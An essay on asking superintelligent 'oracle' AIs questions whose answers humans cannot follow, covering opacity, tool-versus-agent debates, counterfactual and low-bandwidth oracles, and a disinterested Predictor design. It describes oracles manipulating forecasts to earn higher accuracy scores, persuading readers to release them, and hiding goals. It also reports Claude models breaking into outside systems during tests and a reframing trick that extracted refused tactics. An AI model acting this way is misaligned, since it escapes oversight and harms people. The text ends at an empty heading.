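# Asking a superintelligent oracle: human questions answered by computation that humans cannot follow

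## What it means to ask a machine whose reasoning we cannot follow

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he does not yet fully understand it, so people now know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet fully explain why.

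People routinely rely on other people's reasoning. A person who drives over a bridge trusts calculations they have never seen, but an engineer did those calculations and could go through them with anyone who asked. In disconnected inquiry, a term not established in the literature, people pose a question and receive an answer but cannot follow the work between, and only the machine is available to explain it. The practical question is when people may rely on such an answer, and what they can do before and after asking to make that reliance better justified.

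Hindustan Times points out that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing others that a result was true meant explaining why it was true, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Now people can be convinced of a result without such an explanation. How much that matters depends on what the answer is for. A drug company, for example, might be content with correct predictions alone. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine a machine that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They write that it would transform technology, but that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

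### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

An oracle, in writing about AI, is a system that affects the world only by answering the questions people put to it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines it in much the same way. The definition restricts what the system may do and leaves open how clever it is or how it works inside. (In computability theory an oracle is something else: an imaginary device that gives the correct answer to every question of some kind in a single step, by stipulation, even where no computer could. An AI oracle has to compute its answers and can get them wrong.)

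A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in nearly every field. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adopts I. J. Good's definition from the 1960s, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, a system more capable than large organisations of people. A few hundred mathematicians working for a decade might still understand a proof that none of them could follow alone. People could not rely on that kind of group effort to follow a system that outthinks whole organisations.

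Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with three other types of AI, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, briefly defines most of them. Bostrom's example of an oracle is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and nothing else. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, like an industrial robot that welds a seam and stops. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range, as an automated trading system does on a small scale. The robot and trading system examples come from a reader of the guide and are open to dispute. A tool is software that does a job without pursuing any goal of its own, such as a program that finds a school timetable to fit a list of constraints. The types overlap, since an oracle may be a tool or an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit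 of a goal, whose only permitted action is to answer.

Different types of superintelligence would handle the same request differently. An oracle asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis returns a proof or reports that it has none. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Bostrom's book in which an agent that is free to act receives the same problem and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to gain more power to work on it. Yet Bostrom did not think the types differ in what they could ultimately achieve, since each can more or less imitate the others. For example, a genie could build a bridge, and people could build the same bridge by following an oracle's plans. The types do differ in how much they leave under human control, though whether that makes an oracle safer is disputed.

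### Opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Roughly, those are the elements that bear on whether the result is right. People can disagree about which elements these are, as when mathematicians differ over whether a step is part of the justification for a theorem or too trivial to mention.

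By this standard, almost everything is opaque to somebody, because one unknown element is enough. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque in Humphreys' sense to each other, and also to themselves, since people cannot inspect much of what goes on in their own brains. A patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis is already consulting an opaque mind. So the fact that nobody can see how an AI system reached its answer does not by itself set the system apart from a human expert.

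Humphreys used a stronger notion, essential opacity, to describe what is new about computers. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thought most simulations qualify because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Theoretical science had no such processes before the 1940s.

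Humphreys defines essential opacity in terms of what is impossible for people, but he argues from what they can manage in practice. A person with unlimited time and patience could work through any finite computation with a pencil, so the opacity is "essential" only if human lifespan and working speed count as part of human nature, which seems fair. Counting them this way also means that opacity can end without anyone becoming cleverer. Humphreys accepted that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity would disappear. Opacity belongs to a particular method of reaching an answer, and another method may reach the same answer clearly.

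Philosophers have attributed opacity to users' lack of technical skill, to their failure to follow good practice and, as Humphreys does, to the nature of users themselves. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some cases in simulation and machine learning do not arise from such limitations. If that is right, training users better will not remove the opacity in those cases.

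Humphreys also distinguished two ways in which science might depend on machines. In the *hybrid scenario* machines do at least part of the work and people deal with the results, so the models have to suit human minds as well as computers. In the *automated scenario* machines do all of the work, and human abilities no longer need to be considered. *More-than-human science*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, places the present at an advanced stage of the hybrid scenario. Human mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did the computations for the first American space flights; by the Moon missions, less than a decade later, computers did most of them. Simulations then helped physicists work out what to look for in their search for the Higgs boson, and AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts how proteins fold. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*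 (2026) offers a test for whether science is still hybrid. An AI system is a "co-scientist" as long as people do at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, running the experiments or interpreting the results.

An oracle is an extreme case of the hybrid scenario. People ask the question and use the answer, but leave the reasoning in between to the machine. This raises the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament."

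### Three ways of failing to follow

People say that they cannot follow an AI system in at least three different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes people can read a machine's answer even though the process that produced it is hidden. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians could read the paper without knowing how the model had found the argument. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, recognised many things in it "that people had toyed with". Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude, in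 an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, failed to settle the problem but found a lesser result and wrote it up as a paper, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined.

The hidden part of the reasoning can be very long. For a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* puts their output at around 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At 250 words a minute, a person would need some 700 years without sleep to read that. But someone who can follow the finished proof can judge whether it is right without reading the search that led to it. The same is true of proofs by people, who seldom publish their dead ends.

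Every step of the Riemann proof is public. Alpöge published all 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, and anyone who knows the programming language can read them. But at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one reader would need about 24 years to finish. A hundred readers could finish in three months, but each would know only one per cent of the argument, and nobody would know how it all fits together. In Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, and according to Superinteressante, people can very likely rewrite long stretches more concisely.

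An answer can also be short and open to inspection but still baffle people because it depends on concepts they do not have. Mario Krenn's AI programs design physics experiments, including ways of entangling particles of light that no physicist had found. Laboratories have built many of the designs, but Krenn and Champion report that it usually takes weeks to understand the physics behind them. A remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, which Humphreys quotes, explains why more data would not help. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and someone reading it would have no way to recognise turbulence.

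Krenn's group eventually learned the ideas it was missing. *More-than-human science* raises the possibility that some ideas are beyond any human, but this would be hard to confirm, because such an idea would look just like one that nobody has learned yet. The Riemann proof may be unfamiliar as well as long. Keating's first impression was that its approach is "completely different", and the groups that verified it wrote that they look forward to work that will help explain its new ideas, in a statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). If the ideas are the obstacle, a shorter proof will not be enough, and somebody will have to teach those ideas.

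### The choices a user faces

Someone who wants to use an oracle has several choices to make. They must choose a system and consider whether it has any interest in the effects of its answer. They must also choose a question, preferably one whose answer somebody can check, and word it so precisely that a correct answer also solves the problem they had in mind. They can try to look inside the computation. They can test the answer, run it through a checking program or have another AI system criticise it. Then they must decide whether to act, perhaps before any check is complete. They may not work out why the answer is right until much later, if ever.

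How much a person has to trust the machine depends on what they ask. Someone who asks for the factors of a large number can check the answer by multiplying them together, and need not trust the machine at all. There is no such test for which of two economic policies will leave a country better off in thirty years, so a person who asks that has to rely far more on their choice of machine and on whatever they can see of its reasoning.

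### How close present systems come

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are mostly agents, and none is an oracle in the strict sense. They run programs, use other software and send each other messages, 2.7 million of them in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Strict oracles are easier to find in written proposals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues liken to an oracle. It would have no persistent goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation, and it would return a probability for each query and carry nothing over to the next.

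The exchange is rarely a single question followed by a single answer. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me". He could follow the start of the inquiry but not the later parts. People can still use an agent as an oracle by giving it a question and taking only the answer. The same considerations about choosing questions and checking answers then apply, but the agent is not restricted to answering and may be doing other things in the meantime.

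These systems are also not superintelligent at everything. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026 that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. But Understanding AI acknowledges that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* finds that AI has succeeded on problems that people had stated well, with the constraints fixed in advance. That paper dates from May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, but those results fit the description, because the Riemann hypothesis had been stated precisely 167 years earlier. Someone with a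 vaguer question cannot assume that these systems will answer it as well.

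## Choosing an answerer with no interest in what its answer causes

An oracle can only answer questions, but its answers have effects. Someone asks for a cure, a laboratory follows the oracle's recipe, and patients take the resulting drug. If the oracle chose that recipe partly for its effects, the laboratory was carrying out the oracle's plan. So people with an important question need to know whether an oracle has an interest in the effects of its answers, meaning that its choice of answer depends on what the answer would cause. This kind of interest doesn't require feelings. A chess program has an interest in winning in the same sense, because it chooses moves according to whether they lead to a win.

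Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Engineers can cut an oracle off from the internet and wipe its memory after each conversation, but somebody still has to read what it writes. A system much better than people at persuasion might persuade its readers to release it or carry out a harmful plan. The three also found difficulties with ways of shaping the oracle's motives, and gave some advice on what to ask it.

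### Tools and agents

If the danger comes from the oracle's goals, one remedy is to build software that has none. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting this option. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He argued that tools and agents both calculate which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user what it calculated, including the likely consequences and the runners-up. Nothing in the tool's instructions gives it a reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and he expected advanced AI to work like a tool by default.

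Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that "just show people the plan" sounds simple only because it is in English. A program that does it has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search through far more plans than it could ever list, and explain the best one. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so the program has to choose what to tell the user, and someone has to give it a standard for choosing. Suppose the standard is that users end up with accurate beliefs, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program could tell the patient that he will certainly die soon. If he despairs and dies as a result, the forecast will have been accurate, and he will have spent nothing. If the standard is instead a good outcome, the program may do best by telling a useful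 lie. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a later online post, summarizes the reply as saying that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously how people should or will build advanced AI.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents, even if tools are safer, because agents are faster and more intelligent. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast, and a firm that removes the supervisor will win. A system that chooses which data to collect and how long to think also learns more from the same resources than one that uses whatever data it is given, just as a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop with a fraction of the patients. And since an agent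 can always decline to act, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when to hold back. Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is as passive as it looks, because drivers follow its directions and this changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

Karnofsky's default was a poor forecast of what companies would build, since the leading systems of late 2026 are mostly agents. But Gwern's argument is about competition, and a person with one hard question doesn't face the competition that a trading firm does. Mathematicians have waited so long for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they would lose little by using a tool that took twice as long as an agent to find one. However, they can choose only among systems that somebody has built.

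An agent can also do harm without any ambition. Claude models broke into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish the assigned task, and it found no goals beyond that task. A system that only answers questions also has a task, which is usually to answer correctly.

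### Forecasts that change what they forecast

For many questions, being right is a harmless goal to give a machine. People can reward a forecaster for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with what happened and gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. A common one is squared error, which gives a forecast of *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. When the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For an event with a 30 per cent chance, an honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0 has 0.30.

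That reasoning treats *q* as fixed, whatever the forecaster says. But a self-affecting prediction changes the chance of the event it forecasts. A bank run is the textbook case, because depositors who hear that a run is coming rush to withdraw their money. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* makes the true chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Then the only forecast that stays correct after people read it is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

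| Published forecast | True chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For any forecast *p*, the expected error is 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong by 0.1, but they make the future easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the mistake adds. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore scores better by steering events. Forecasts of 0 and 1 get the same score, even though the first leaves a 10 per cent chance of a run and the second a 90 per cent chance.

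The system does not have to understand any of this. If its developers train it by trial and error, rewarding it for how well its published forecasts score, extreme forecasts will score better, so it will produce more of them. The effect depends on how strongly readers react. In examples of this form, an extreme forecast scores best whenever the number multiplying *p* is above one half (here it is 0.8). With a weaker reaction, the best-scoring forecast may be more moderate, but it is usually still not the honest one. More generally, questions about the world get easier to answer if something simplifies or controls the world first, which Gwern lists among Bostrom's worries about oracles.

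### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, in work from 2017 onwards, proposed a way to take away this incentive. A counterfactual oracle earns its score only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. The procedure goes like this:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer will become known later, such as whether a bank will face a run this month.
2. The oracle writes its answer to a sealed file.
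3. A random device that the oracle cannot influence decides whether anyone will see the file. Say that it hides one answer in a hundred.
4. If the answer stays hidden, a program waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and deletes it. If people get to read the answer, the oracle receives the same fixed score whatever it wrote.

The oracle has to write its answer without information about whether people will read it. If people will read it, nothing the oracle writes will change its score. If they won't, the answer cannot affect depositors, so the true chance of a run is fixed and the ordinary reasoning about proper scoring rules applies. The oracle's best policy is therefore to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. If a run has a 0.3 chance in that case, the oracle answers 0.3.

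Publication then moves the true chance to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, so the published number is slightly out of date as soon as readers see it. Publishing 0.34 would not fix this, because the chance would then move to 0.372, and repeated corrections would approach 0.5. For a warning, though, the unread chance may be what people want. An engineer who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody acts.

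The oracle learns only from the answers that are hidden from users. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, users lose only 1 per cent of what they ask for, but training the oracle on 10,000 scored answers takes about a million questions. Hiding half of all answers would reduce that to 20,000 questions. Users cannot safely ask again when an answer is hidden, because they might read and act on the second reply before the program has scored the first. The score would then depend on a world that the oracle had influenced.

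The method also needs an outcome that can be observed without anyone reading the answer. Predicting a bank run meets this condition, and so does factoring a large number, since a program can test a proposed factor. But a plan for reducing poverty has no result until somebody carries it out. And the argument assumes that the oracle cares only about its score. Training rewards high scores, but it could still produce a system that pursues something else that happened to go along with them.

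### Picking from a short list

Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much an answer can contain. People write a short list of possible answers, check that any of them would be acceptable, and let the oracle pick one. A pick from 16 options carries four bits of information, as much as four yes-or-no answers. A page of free text carries thousands of bits, enough for a persuasive argument or a piece of software with a hidden flaw. If a chemist has 16 compounds, all safe to handle, and asks which to test first, the worst the oracle can do with one reply is waste a test. People read every answer and score it by trying it out.

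Making the oracle pick from a list protects people against clever messages, but not against self-affecting predictions. An oracle that has to choose between "run" and "no run" can still announce a run, and in the bank example it would be right nine times out of ten. A hundred picks from lists of 16 also carry 400 bits, enough to spell out a 50-character message, so the design works only if the oracle treats each question separately, without planning across them. The biggest limitation is that somebody has to write the list, which is feasible for a choice among compounds but not for candidate proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

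### Training a predictor without rewarding consequences

Armstrong's designs assume that the oracle will pursue a score, and try to ensure that steering the world does not raise that score. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to train a system that does not pursue anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed argument for the core of the "Scientist AI" that Bengio's group proposed in 2025. It traces the problem of AI systems pursuing goals to the way companies train language models. The models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and may pick up something like those goals. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which rewards the answers for their effect on a reader and is known to produce flattery.

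Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a broad set of starting assumptions, called the prior, on a fixed body of evidence. They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior and the evidence, not on what those answers would cause. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be mistaken.

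Every record in the evidence first has to be marked either as a fact, meaning a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proved statement, or as a "communication act", meaning that somebody said something. Most text goes into the second group. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes a true record that the society made this claim in 2025. Whether the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes a separate, unobserved question, and the Predictor has to give it a probability as part of explaining why anyone made the claim. A user can then ask whether something is true without getting an imitation of what people would say about it. Text in which people express ambitions or try to deceive each other also becomes evidence about those people, and the Predictor gets no reward for imitating it.

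Training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning towards future outcomes, which gives present agents much of their ability. Less obviously, it also rules out saving several versions of a system and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often after release. In the bank example, that might be the version that caused the most predictable panic. People may add the observed effects of a released answer to the evidence for a future training run, as ordinary records.

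Bengio and colleagues also state this condition mathematically, as a symmetry. If we swap two futures that the prior treats as equally likely throughout the description of the world, training should treat the swapped Predictors just as it treated the originals. They illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time, where a published forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. If a Predictor itself has the symmetry, any push it gives the counter at +3 must be matched by an opposite push at −3. It therefore cannot drive the counter to +5 from every starting point, since that would require a push to the right in both places. It could still drive the counter to zero, because swapping left and right leaves that target unchanged, and they acknowledge that the symmetry does not prevent this.

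The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It can estimate the chance of a bank run if a given forecast is published, and ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, then searches for a forecast that remains correct after publication. In the bank example, that forecast is 0.5. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful. If no forecast would remain correct, it can choose the one that comes closest.

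A guardrail then determines whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. If the chance of a bank run is 0.3 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 0.5 raises the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, an increase by a factor of about 2.3. A guardrail that blocks any answer that doubles the odds would withhold this forecast. For the same bank, a system rewarded for accuracy therefore gives 0 or 1, a counterfactual oracle gives 0.3, and the Scientist AI computes the correct answer of 0.5 but may withhold it.

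### What the theorem bounds

Perfect training would produce the posterior, but real training is imperfect, and some of the Predictors it could produce might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of getting a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They use the posterior to measure this increase because nobody knows the true probabilities.

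They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to loss, a single number for how far a Predictor's answers depart from the posterior overall. Before training, when the Predictor's settings are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous. Let *R* be the largest such fraction in any band. Training may raise the dangerous share of a band, and *C* is a limit on how many times over it can do so. The theorem says that at every step of training,

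probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a trillion and training could multiply the dangerous share by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra because the definitions of *C* and *R* already contain most of the argument, so the important question is whether both numbers are small.

For *R*, the argument is that the harms in question require many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 healthy users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. To allow this, the Predictor would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous fraction would be 10 to the power of −20,000. For *C*, the argument is that training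 which ignores consequences does not select for those rare Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

As Bengio and colleagues point out, that calculation assumes independence only for illustration, and the theorem does not assume it. But without independence, the fraction could be far larger. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand failed to learn from its evidence that flattery can make people dependent. It might make all 10,000 errors together, and the fraction would then be closer to one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues accept that *R* could be large if harmful errors line up with the ways Predictors commonly vary. They argue that a misunderstanding on this scale would conflict with the rest of what the Predictor has learned, across paraphrases, implications and contradictions, and so would raise its loss. That would help, but it might move the faulty Predictor only into a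 slightly worse band, where it would still count.

Researchers could test part of this by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not establish it, and nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly. A weaker result, which does not depend on *C* being small, is that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. This still assumes that the posterior's own answers, taken together, stay within the limit on harm. A hundred answers might each raise the odds by 1 per cent, too little for any guardrail to detect, and together multiply the odds by 2.7.

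### Objections and replies

One objection the paper discusses is the problem of the bank run, that a capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor trains on a fixed record, so nothing it causes later can improve its score, and that it can't carry out a long plan because it keeps no memory between queries. This seems right within a single training run, but whether it holds over several years depends on what developers do. A company that drops its unpopular Predictors and builds on the popular ones is selecting for effects on customers, even if its training code doesn't reward those effects.

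Another worry is that training could produce a system with hidden goals that behaves well until the stakes are high. The sparsity argument applies here too. Whatever happens inside the system, it can cause the specified harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and such patterns are rare and incur high loss. The case for safety therefore doesn't require detecting the hidden goals, but it is subject to all the uncertainty about *R*.

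A related objection is that a system's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. The design's Explainer proposes plain-language statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability and can combine them into its answer. People can read those statements, and training penalizes the Predictor when a rationale does not support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the system may represent some things in ways that it never puts into words.

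It is also unclear whether the Predictor would learn to answer factual questions in fields like politics or history, where nearly all the evidence consists of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact often explains many claims by different people in different languages, so representing the fact helps a system explain its evidence compactly. They treat this as a premise for experiments to test. For a moral statement such as "torture is wrong", they promise only that the Predictor would accurately record who said it, not that it would determine whether the statement is true.

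Gwern's objection that a system that never acts may be much less capable than one that can run experiments and use tools also arises here. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search and run experiments, under rules that people can inspect, and feed the results to the Predictor as evidence. In principle, this answers the objection about gathering data, but it does less to address speed, because every proposed action would have to wait for the guardrail. The Scientist AI is also still only a design. Bengio and colleagues describe what preparing the evidence must achieve but do not supply a finished method, and they do not want to start from an existing language model, so nobody can yet choose a Scientist AI to answer a question.

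### Mistakes, agents and misuse

A disinterested Predictor could still do a lot of damage by being wrong. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the evidence is good enough for the posterior to reflect a given danger. The guardrail may not help in such cases, because it relies on the same Predictor. If nothing in the evidence suggests that a new compound is toxic, the Predictor will recommend the compound and estimate that recommending it is safe.

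Developers can also put a disinterested Predictor inside an agent. The scaffold may take suggestions from an untrusted AI agent and use the Predictor only to screen them. The whole system then has goals even though the Predictor does not. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such systems, and of several interacting Predictors, to later work. The guarantee covers only the Predictor, but the separation is still useful because people know which part to watch.

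Finally, an oracle with no interest in what its answers cause also has no interest in who uses them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an oracle that advises a defender and an attacker without being able to tell them apart. The paper starts with a familiar trick, in which Claude refused to help someone make a coworker unhappy but supplied a list of tactics when the same person claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch out for.

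Mattsson and colleagues examine whether a cleverer answer could avoid the problem by modelling the conflict as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that, in a very broad class of these games, public advice that always lets the defender work out the best defence also lets an equally capable attacker work out the best attack, because the best attack against a known defence is much easier to calculate. The result matters only if the attacker could not have found the best attack without the advice, and it does not apply directly to situations where both sides could gain.

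In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one of them picks the right place, that person gets all of it. If both are right or both are wrong, they split it equally. With no advice, each can expect half. If an oracle tells only the defender where to look, the defender's expected share rises to three quarters, but if it tells both, they are back to half each. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the truth helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker. Revealing the whole truth does not achieve this.

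## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

People who consult an oracle can choose questions whose answers they can test for themselves. This is useful because nobody can yet be sure that an oracle has no interest in the effects of its answers. If it answers a testable question wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, it can waste its users' time, but they are unlikely to accept the answer.

### Predictions and problems

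Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish predictions from problems in their advice on what to ask an oracle. A prediction is about what will happen, such as whether a bank will fail this year, while a problem calls for something that meets a requirement, such as a proof or a machine part. People can test a solution before they rely on it, but they can check a prediction only against events, and by then they may have acted on it. A single prediction may also be impossible to prove wrong. If an oracle gives the bank a 30 per cent chance of failing, either outcome is consistent with the forecast.

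Solutions to problems are not always easier to check than predictions, though. Anyone can check tomorrow's weather forecast in a day, but fully testing a design for a bridge meant to last a century takes a hundred years. So Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also prefer questions whose answers are checkable, reversible and understandable. They contrast asking for a better bulldozer with asking how to reorganise an economy. A construction firm can try a new bulldozer on one site, go back to the old model if it disappoints, and take the machine apart to see how it works. A government can't try out a whole economy in advance. If the plan fails after five years, the government can't restore the firms that closed, and it may never find out which part of the plan was at fault.

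An answer can have one of these qualities without the others. The factors of a bank's secret encryption key are easy to check, but correct factors are dangerous to hold, and nobody can undo their publication. Mathematicians can stop using a theorem at any time, even if they never understood its proof.

People can sometimes replace a request for a prediction with a question whose answer they can check sooner. If an engineer asks for the chance that a dam will fail within ten years, the answer may take ten years to test. If she asks where the dam is weakest, she can drill there next week. If she finds a crack, she doesn't need to know how the oracle found it. But if the oracle reports that there is no weak spot, she has learned much less, because it may have missed one or withheld it.

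### Why checking can cost so much less than solving

RSA encryption uses a large public number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Whoever finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored one of them in September 2026, using Claude and idle GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* puts the work at about ten days on thousands of chips. A single chip would have needed more than fifty years.

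Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors on a short web page. Multiplying the factors by the method taught in schools takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits, plus the additions. At five seconds a product, a patient person could do the products in about 25 hours, and a computer needs a tiny fraction of a second. A reader with a calculator can at least make a start. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, and the product of those endings itself ends in 269391, as RSA-896 does. This would catch most copying errors, but a cheat could easily invent two numbers with suitable endings, so only the full multiplication settles the matter. (It doesn't show that the factors are prime, but computers have quick tests for that too.)

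The check works even when people are wrong about where the answer came from. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had factored a slightly smaller number, RSA-260, earlier that month. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu first posted a 130-digit factor and credited "good old paper and pencil". Anyone could confirm the factor by dividing RSA-260 by it, but the magazine guessed that he had spent months trying primes at random, seemingly without AI. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he had actually run a known algorithm on GPUs for about two weeks, with AI agents helping to write and tune the code.

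Solving also gets harder much faster than checking. RSA-250, the previous record, took 2,700 years of processor time spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation. Its factors are only five digits longer, so multiplying them to check the answer takes about 8 per cent more work.

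In computer science, NP is a large class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers are easy to check. Each yes answer has a certificate, which is extra output that lets a weaker party check the answer without redoing the work. The checking time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Does this number have a factor smaller than a billion?" is in NP, and the certificate is the factor. "Can these 400 classes fit into 30 rooms without a clash?" is also in NP, with a timetable as its certificate.

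The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer, as well as check, within that sort of time. Every question in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved that factoring, or anything else in NP, lies outside P. An oracle might therefore discover a fast way to factor numbers. Its users would not need to know the method, because they could still check the factors by multiplying them.

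### Testing a product without recomputing it

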